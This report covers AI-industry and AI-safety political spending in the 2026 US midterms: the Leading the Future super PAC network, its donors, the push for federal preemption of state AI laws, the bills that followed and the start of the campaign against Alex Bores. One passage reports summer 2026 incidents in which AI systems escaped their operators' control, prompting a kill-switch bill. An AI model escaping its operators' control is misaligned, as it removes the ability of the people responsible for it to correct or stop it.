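# Policy aims of the OpenAI- and Andreessen Horowitz-backed super PACs in the 2026 US midterms

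## The groups, their donors and how they spend

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, halfway through the presidential term, US voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and many governors and state legislators. AI companies, their investors and their critics put money into these races, mostly through outside groups. One of the largest was Leading the Future (LTF), a network of political committees. Almost all of its reported money came from the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. LTF wanted Congress to write a single national standard for AI that would override state AI laws, which lawyers call federal preemption.

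American law caps what a person may give directly to a candidate, but a super PAC, a type of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its advertising with them. Its main tool is the independent expenditure, which is reported spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance. A 501(c)(4), named after a clause of the tax code, is a non-profit that may do some political work and need not publish its donors.

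Much of the spending in 2026 came before the autumn. Each party usually picks its candidate in a primary, an earlier vote among its own supporters. In a safe seat, which one party is almost certain to win in November, that party's primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries, so the same advertising budget can have more effect.

### The network and its model

LTF launched publicly in August 2025. In its launch announcement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), LTF said it had more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed". Its listed supporters were a16z, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. LTF said it would support "pro-innovation" candidates of both parties, oppose politicians who wanted to constrain or delay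 AI development, and start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

Two political consultants run the network. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, founded the digital campaign firm Targeted Victory and worked as a digital director on Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Vlasto was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose largest donors included a16z.

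LTF copied Fairshake's method. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as building a very large war chest, then using the money to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and to help allies, or possible allies, in both parties. Fairshake's reputation rests on the 2024 elections. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) credits it with helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic, and with spending $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. It is hard to tell how much the money affected the results, since Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried by about 11 points. But the method can work without such proof, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose after a campaign on that scale has a reason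 to leave the industry alone.

The network has five bodies:

- Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, collects the large gifts and passes them on. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) recorded no independent expenditures by LTF itself as of early June 2026.
- Think Big, a super PAC, buys advertising in Democratic races.
- American Mission, also a super PAC, does the same in Republican races.
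- Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centers, began to run advertisements only in mid-October 2026. All of the $2.51 million in independent expenditures that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists for it supported one Republican, Darline Graham of South Carolina.
- Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), runs issue advertising, which promotes a policy instead of asking people to vote for someone. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at its launch that it would spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring.

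The party split lets the same donors support Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile of the network by a project that tracks political influence, argues that these layers obscure where the money comes from. That is only partly true of the super PACs, because anyone can trace a transfer from Think Big back to LTF and look up LTF's donors. Money from Build American AI cannot be traced back to its donors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that the network's super PACs had used shell companies to hide who received their payments.

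### Who gave

Nearly all the reported money arrived in four large payments. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 covers two of the Brockmans' gifts and the first from a16z. A further *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the following quarter, when a16z made its second gift. The news site NOTUS found two smaller gifts in the filings of the party arms.

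| Donor | Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management | 22 August 2025 | $25 million | LTF |
| Perplexity | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 | LTF |
| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | LTF |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | LTF |
| Ron Conway | 21 October 2025 | $500,000 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | Late 2025 | $250,000 | American Mission |
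| A16Z Capital Management | 11 February 2026 | $25 million | LTF |

Both a16z payments came from a company, A16Z Capital Management, and LTF attributed half of each to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders. The records therefore list the firm as a $50 million donor and each founder as a $25 million donor, but these entries all refer to the same $50 million.

The label "OpenAI-backed" refers to money from Greg Brockman, not from the company, which appears in LTF's filing only as his employer. News coverage often blurred this distinction. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), for example, has "Super PACs backed by OpenAI" in its subtitle but names Brockman in the text. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI stated on 1 June that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that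 the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct LTF.

Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told a reporter in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. LTF's spokesman replied that neither LTF nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI also denied giving to Build American AI. Public records cannot settle the dispute because Build American AI does not publish its donors. They do show that OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC, and LTF's filings list no gift from the company.

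### Why the totals differ

The network announced much larger sums than its super PACs reported. In February 2026 it said it had raised more than $125 million, a figure reported in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. By mid-April the figure had risen to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. LTF's filings by those dates recorded receipts of $50.3 million through December and $75.5 million through March, including interest.

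Part of the explanation is that the $140 million covered LTF "and its affiliated groups", which include Build American AI, a non-profit that files no public list of donors. There is some evidence that this non-profit had a good deal of money of its own. LTF's filings through March list only one gift to it, of $500,000, but a 2025 campaign by the two groups for federal preemption cost $10 million, according to Transformer. LTF's running costs in 2025 were only about $540,000, and the two party arms ended that year with almost all of their money unspent. Most of the $10 million therefore almost certainly came from gifts that do not appear in any of these filings.

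Unpaid pledges may account for some of the rest. An announced total can include a pledge as soon as it is made, while an FEC report includes only money received. The $100 million announced at the launch was described as "committed". In the autumn of 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. LTF has not published a breakdown of either announced total, so the share made up of pledges is unknown.

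Citation Needed reports that LTF raised $75.1 million and puts the total for its network at $80.8 million. The network total adds $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission, but $5 million of Think Big's money was a transfer from LTF and so appears to be counted twice. Excluding that transfer, the super PACs raised about $75.9 million from outside donors.

### The position in the summer of 2026

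LTF gave each of its two party arms $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026, and $10 million between April and June. It also gave $3 million in March to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

This was the latest public figure for LTF's reserves throughout July and August, since the next quarterly report was not due until 15 October. Fundraising also appears to have slowed. LTF began April with $51.1 million, and $20 million in transfers would have reduced that to $31.1 million. The actual balance was only slightly higher, so LTF is unlikely to have received a new gift as large as the earlier ones. Citation Needed's later total for LTF's contributions is still $75.1 million.

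At the time, the balance looked like a threat, and Axios wrote that the biggest spending might still lie ahead. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By then, LTF had given the party arms $40 million, more than the $37.6 million that Citation Needed counts for the whole network's independent expenditures across the election cycle.

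### Public First and the other groups

The LTF network's main opponent was Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set it up a few months after LTF's launch. Its structure is similar to LTF's, with one super PAC for Democratic races (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republican races (Defending Our Values) and one for both (Public First PAC). But the group at the top, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) rather than a super PAC, so it does not have to name its donors. A large part of Public First's election money reaches the super PACs from Public First Action, which gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million between April and June 2026 alone.

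This makes the two sides hard to compare. Public First's three super PACs together held only about $2.1 million at the end of June, against LTF's $31.5 million, and Axios concluded that the safety groups were far behind. But two weeks earlier, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's claim that it had raised more than $80 million to date. The gap between that and the LTF network's $140 million is proportionally much smaller. The $80 million and $140 million totals both come from the groups themselves, and outsiders cannot fully check either.

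Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is Public First Action's best-known donor. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not go towards the election of any candidate. Anthropic's $40 million therefore did not itself pay for election advertising, though money for education can free other gifts for campaigns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in May to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). Employees of AI companies did not always side with their executives, and staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million.

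News stories about LTF often mention two other industry operations. Meta funded separate super PACs, giving $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million to a Republican committee, Forge the Future, and a Democratic one, Making Our Tomorrow. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, pledged around $100 million, according to The Next Web. It planned to choose whom to support by scoring lawmakers on their loyalty to President Trump's AI agenda.

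## The law they wanted: one federal AI standard in place of state rules

LTF openly wanted a single national standard for AI but was much less open about what it should require. Those requirements matter because Congress could preempt state rules in very different ways, from passing a strict law that applies everywhere to stopping states from regulating without replacing their rules.

### What LTF asked for

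In its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted, LTF promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda". It said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain the lead in AI, or make it harder to bring the technology's benefits to the public. The announcement does not name any state law LTF wanted to remove, any duty AI developers should accept, or any agency that should enforce such a duty. LTF left policy development and a scorecard of legislators to the network's non-profit side.

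Moffatt and Vlasto were more direct about state laws in a statement to the Wall Street Journal, which Fortune (2025) quoted. They said "a vast force" wanted to slow AI deployment and "erect a patchwork of regulation". "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for differing state laws.

The network described the national standard several more times over the next year. In November 2025 Nathan Leamer of Build American AI said there was public demand for "a uniform national approach to AI". In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that they would judge candidates on their commitment to "a national regulatory framework". By May, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the phrase had become "a strong and smart national regulatory framework", one that would create jobs, beat China and protect "the safety of kids, users and communities". In July The Next Web reported that the network was judging candidates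 on their support for a "responsible national framework".

The later wording is friendlier to regulation than the launch announcement, and it came as voters were growing warier of AI. It still contains no list of duties. The statements do not specify whether a developer would have to report a dangerous incident, who would receive the report, or what the penalty for failing to report would be. LTF also did not say whether state laws should lapse before a federal standard was ready to replace them.

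This vagueness is useful to a group that supports candidates in both parties, because a Democrat who wants independent audits of AI models and a Republican who wants hardly any rules can both favour a "national framework".

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described LTF's actual position as "preemption of state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard". LTF's own statements do not go that far, since they nearly always mention a national framework, but there are two reasons to take the description seriously. When LTF began its largest advertising campaign for preemption, in November 2025, the proposal circulating in Congress was to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The Wall Street Journal had also reported, when LTF launched, that its position would mostly match that of David Sacks, the White House adviser. The White House's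 proposals are therefore probably the best guide to what the network would have accepted.

### The state laws at stake

The state laws in dispute fall into two main groups. The first covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. The best known of these laws is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims.

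Colorado's 2024 AI Act requires reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that play a large part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. It applies to the companies that build these systems and to many of the businesses that use them, so it covers far more firms than SB 53 does. Colorado's legislators found the law hard to put into practice, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

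States considered many other proposals besides these laws. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025 alone, from disclosure rules to safety testing and bans on new data centers. Such totals, which the industry often cites as a measure of the patchwork of state rules, overstate it because most bills die and many of the rest have nothing to do with how a company develops a model.

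Even some supporters of preemption thought the two groups of laws should be treated differently. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argued in *An America First Federal AI Framework* that Congress should distinguish protections "such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so on that view the case for keeping it is stronger than the case for keeping Colorado's Act.

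### Four forms of preemption

The duty to report incidents shows how much the effect of a federal standard depends on its form. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Congress could write a weaker duty of its own, for example by giving developers 30 days to report to a federal agency.

| Form | What Congress does | What is left of California's 15-day rule |
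|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Bars states from enforcing AI laws for a set period | Nothing that California can enforce. Unless Congress also passes the 30-day rule, no developer has to report at all. |
| Federal ceiling | Sets a national duty and bars states from asking for more | The 30-day federal rule replaces it. |
| Federal floor | Sets a national minimum and lets states go further | All of it. Developers report to California within 15 days and to the federal agency within 30. |
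| Funding condition | Withholds federal money from states that enforce AI laws | The rule stays valid, but California must suspend it or lose the money. |

Legislators can combine these forms. The Senate's 2025 proposal would have imposed a moratorium through a funding condition, and a House draft of June 2026 combined federal duties with a ceiling that would expire after three years.

The range of state laws that Congress overrides can matter more than the strength of the federal duty that replaces them. If Congress barred every state law on the development of AI models but required only incident reports, California would lose its whistleblower protection along with its 15-day rule. No federal protection would replace it, so for whistleblowers the law would have the same effect as a moratorium. State attorneys general would also lose the power to bring cases, and enforcement would depend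 on how willing the federal agency was to act.

### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

The first attempt at preemption failed eight weeks before LTF launched. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their main budget bill. Such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule it may contain only budget matters. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend internet service.

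Under the ten-year Senate version, as Reason described it, the commerce secretary could withhold $500 million in new BEAD funds from any state found to be "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models". The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this as a budget matter after the Senate Commerce Committee specified that the condition did not cover all of the $42 billion that Congress had already set aside for BEAD. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still argued that the text put the full $42 billion at risk, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The amount mattered because many states could have turned down a share of $500 million to keep their AI laws, but few could have given up their share of $42 billion.

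Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety, privacy and the rights of recording artists. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws.

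The exemption would have covered general laws that affected AI only if they did so "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Mintz (2025), a law firm. Someone would have had to decide what counted as undue, and a law that placed special duties on chatbots might well have failed the test. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision, as Axios (2025) reported. The final version would have required any state that took a share of the $500 million to freeze enforcement for five years, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House* (2025).

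The margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for the amendment, because his deal had collapsed and he no longer had the votes. Almost no senator would defend that text on the floor that night, but some of the 99 who voted for the amendment may have supported another form of national standard. The vote also showed that Republican states had AI laws of their own that their governors and senators wanted to keep, which later negotiators had to take into account.

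### A second attempt and an executive order

On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which attracts proposals that could not pass alone because Congress passes it every year.

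Five days later, on 24 November, LTF and Build American AI launched their $10 million campaign for preemption, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). The campaign had no visible effect on the defense bill, which Congress passed in December without the preemption language. The bill did include provisions on military and intelligence use of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

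President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court and required a review to identify state laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs or build in ideological bias. It also restricted some federal funding, including BEAD money, for states that did not comply, reviving the method the Senate had just rejected.

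In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argues that differing state laws make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", and that some interfere with interstate commerce by reaching beyond state borders. He also says Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That last claim is overstated, because Colorado's Act requires reasonable care and does not prescribe a model's output, though a cautious company might respond by adjusting its model's results.

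An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would still have to persuade a judge, case by case, that a state law violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Trump acknowledged this limit in the order by calling on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase his officials used again the following spring.

### The White House's appeal to Congress

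In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations in the four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is the clearest statement of what the administration, and probably LTF, wanted.

On the state side, Congress should preempt AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, even where AI was involved. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and control over how their own agencies use AI. But the administration wanted three limits on them:

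- States should not regulate the development of AI, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.
- They should not burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.
- They should not punish a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

The administration's proposals for federal rules went furthest on children's safety. AI services that minors are likely to use would need some form of age check and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The administration proposed very little for frontier models. It wanted Congress to rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards" rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. It also wanted national-security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and to consult their developers. The framework contains no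 federal duty to report incidents or publish safety plans.

The framework would have severely weakened SB 53, which regulates developers, without replacing its reporting rule. The proposal offered a federal standard for children's safety, but for frontier safety it amounted to a moratorium on state rules with no end date.

The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the document in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). It argued that the moratorium fight had produced a consensus, "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework", and that the White House had now begun to fill in that framework. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were more cautious. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, they judged that Congress was unlikely to pass the recommendations as they stood and read them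 as a starting point for negotiation.

Under the proposed deal, Republicans would get preemption, and Democrats and worried parents would get federal online-safety rules. The Next Web reported in July that the deal had "yet to land". One obstacle was disagreement over whether the online-safety rules should also displace state law. When a House subcommittee took up more than a dozen online-safety bills in December 2025, the narrow ones had support from both parties, but members disagreed on this question over the broader ones.

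Preemption also needed Democratic votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans held 53 seats. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, which advised safety advocates against a bargain on preemption, argued that Democrats would ask for more and more exemptions and that each one would lose Republican votes, leaving "no stable equilibrium". The Cruz–Blackburn deal, for example, collapsed over exemptions even though both negotiators were Republicans.

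### The bills of summer 2026

By the time the House produced a serious draft, the politics had changed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI traced the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. He wrote that Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks then began to take them seriously.

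On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It included federal duties for frontier developers, which the White House had left out. The syndication site ArcaMax reported that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frontier safety frameworks. In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the preemption clause as "focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development", which would include SB 53 and the RAISE Act but much less clearly Colorado's Act.

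The sponsors made their case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They praised the work of California, New York and Illinois, and argued that people in every state needed the same protection: "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Obernolte and Trahan objected that state laws protected too few people, whereas LTF objected that those laws burdened developers.

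Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to the draft among groups representing industry, civil society and labor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In July, Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but concluded that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written.

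Bullock calls the clause "sweeping" and the Future of Privacy Forum calls it "focused," and both descriptions are reasonable. The ban is limited to rules on model development, which is narrow compared with the 2025 moratorium that covered almost every kind of AI regulation. But it would still block any new state rule on frontier models for three years, including rules against dangers that the federal duties do not address. Three years is a long time in a field where models change within months. The ban would then expire unless Congress voted to extend it, which preserves some role for the states.

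On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and four others as original cosponsors. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described the bill as the draft's "frontier-oversight core" and counted seven weeks from draft to bill, which is fast for Congress. The bill set duties by size of developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed among them documentation for each model, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary said these uniform standards were meant partly to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

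Several safety and policy groups welcomed the FRONTIER Act. In a statement of support carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that accountable private verifiers could keep up better. Supporters of a single standard could now point to a text that set out duties. In July and August, though, LTF still described its aim in the same broad phrases as in the spring, and these fitted the White House's four-page document as well as the FRONTIER Act.

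Most of the other bills pending that summer were narrower. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) for August lists, for example, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would ban fraudulent digital impersonation, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers copies of a person's voice and likeness. None of the bills became law before the election. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor.

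Senators had turned their attention from state laws to the models themselves. A series of incidents that summer, in which AI systems escaped their operators' control, had alarmed both parties. By mid-September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but no vote was scheduled on any of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

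A coalition of safety, consumer and civic groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government would set and enforce (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups also asked for minimum federal standards that states could add to, and wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

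### The case for one standard, and the replies

LTF's supporters argued most often that separate state rules make compliance costly. A company that sells the same product in every state may face fifty sets of definitions, forms and deadlines. A large firm can hire lawyers to handle them, but a start-up may not be able to, which is why Trump singled out start-ups in his order.

This is a serious point about Colorado's Act, which reaches many smaller companies and which the state's own legislators needed more time to make workable. It is a weak point about the frontier laws, because SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold that Obernolte and Trahan chose for their draft. A start-up would not have to write or publish a safety framework. The frontier laws also resemble one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging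 consensus, in state bills and abroad, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Where states require much the same document, a developer can write it once and adapt it.

States can also make their AI laws more alike without Congress, by copying each other. OpenAI was working state by state in 2026, an approach its chief strategist called "reverse federalism", according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). Meanwhile, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president was campaigning to replace state rules with a federal standard. If similar state laws can produce a workable national standard, the cost of differing laws is a weaker reason for preemption than LTF suggested.

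Competition with China was the argument with the widest appeal, because few politicians want to be responsible for losing a technology race. It depends on three claims: state rules slow American developers, the delay is long enough to matter, and Chinese developers do not face similar delays. In its statements, LTF asserts the conclusion without estimating any of these. The second claim is hard to believe of SB 53, since publishing a safety plan and reporting an incident take staff time but do not delay model training. A law that required approval before release, or a state ban on new data centers, could cause real delay. The argument therefore supports preempting some kinds of state law much better than others. The third claim is also doubtful, because China has had binding national rules for public generative AI services since 2023.

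Public distrust of AI also complicates the argument. CFR reports that 26 percent of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 percent have negative ones, and calls this hostility a strategic risk for the United States. If people who distrust AI block data centers and resist using the products, rules that reassure them could help the country compete. No one has measured whether this benefit would outweigh any harm the rules do to competitiveness.

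The interstate argument has the strongest basis. Developers train a model in one state and offer it in all of them, so a California law affects people who never voted for California's legislators. Tech Policy Press' *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, an opinion piece in favor of the White House framework, warns that the strictest state's rules "could become the de facto national standard". The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and Congress could almost certainly use it to preempt state laws on frontier models.

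Trump's order went further and suggested that some state laws were already unlawful because of their effects in other states. That claim is much harder to defend, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all of the affected farms were out of state. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike is not invalid just because it changes how businesses operate across the country. The interstate argument is a good reason for Congress to write a standard, but without one, it gives a court little reason to strike down SB 53.

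The interstate argument also conflicts with the complaint about a patchwork. If developers everywhere follow the strictest state's rules, they are in practice complying with one standard. It is still legitimate to object to who wrote that standard and how strict it is, since Californians should not set policy for Texans by default, but that objection has nothing to do with the burden of conflicting rules.

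Opponents of preemption had one reply to all three arguments. Congress had passed no general AI safety standard, so the states were the only source of binding rules on frontier models. Removing state laws before Congress acted would leave a gap of unknown length. It would also give the industry less reason to help fill that gap, because companies would no longer need a federal compromise to get relief from strict laws in California and New York.

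The strength of this reply depends on what Congress offers in return. It is close to decisive against the 2025 moratorium, which contained no safety duties, and against the half of the White House's recommendations that dealt with frontier AI. It is weaker against the Great American AI Act, which would have extended safety duties to developers wherever they were based and given the federal government information it lacked. Steinhauser's test is useful because it turns a dispute about federalism into a line-by-line comparison of the protections a federal law would remove and those it would supply. LTF never published a proposal specific enough for that comparison.

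### The position in December 2026

Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. Any changes to SB 53, the RAISE Act or Colorado's Act were still up to the states and the courts.

The most serious proposals in Congress had moved away from LTF's aim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

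| Bill | Sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations check models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model. Independent organizations carry out the checks. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, models must meet government standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. |

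All three would leave stronger state laws in force, so on that point they are federal floors. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A year earlier, the main proposal before Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Under a federal floor for incident reporting, a developer would have to meet any new federal requirement and still report to California within 15 days.

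The administration had also changed course. In March it had told Congress not to create a new regulator. By October a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force had put an official, Emil Michael, in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. By December the Force had ordered frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year. Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The states were therefore no longer the only ones pressing frontier developers, though a later president could drop these demands far more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

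None of the three bills was close to passing. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature and, in the Senate, some Republican votes. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Preemption could return as a concession to win wider Republican support. Trahan said she was still in talks with Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act but was not a sponsor of the new one.

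## New York's 12th District: the campaign against Alex Bores

While Congress debated preemption, LTF campaigned against Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly. Bores drafted the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law and one of the state laws LTF wanted to override. In October 2025 he entered the primary to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the House. Think Big, LTF's arm for Democratic races, spent $8.16 million opposing him. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists 17 candidates the committee spent money on up to 1 December 2026. Bores is the only one it opposed, and spending against him makes up 43 percent of its independent expenditures.

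The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is a very safe Democratic seat, so the primary on 23 June 2026 was the vote that mattered.

### What the RAISE Act requires

Bores wrote a first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024 and sent it to "all of the major developers" for comment. He asked for more comments on a second draft that December, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the Senate, and the legislature passed it in June 2025.

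That version, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its safety tests. It could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

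Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces nearly all of the original.

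| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm covered | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
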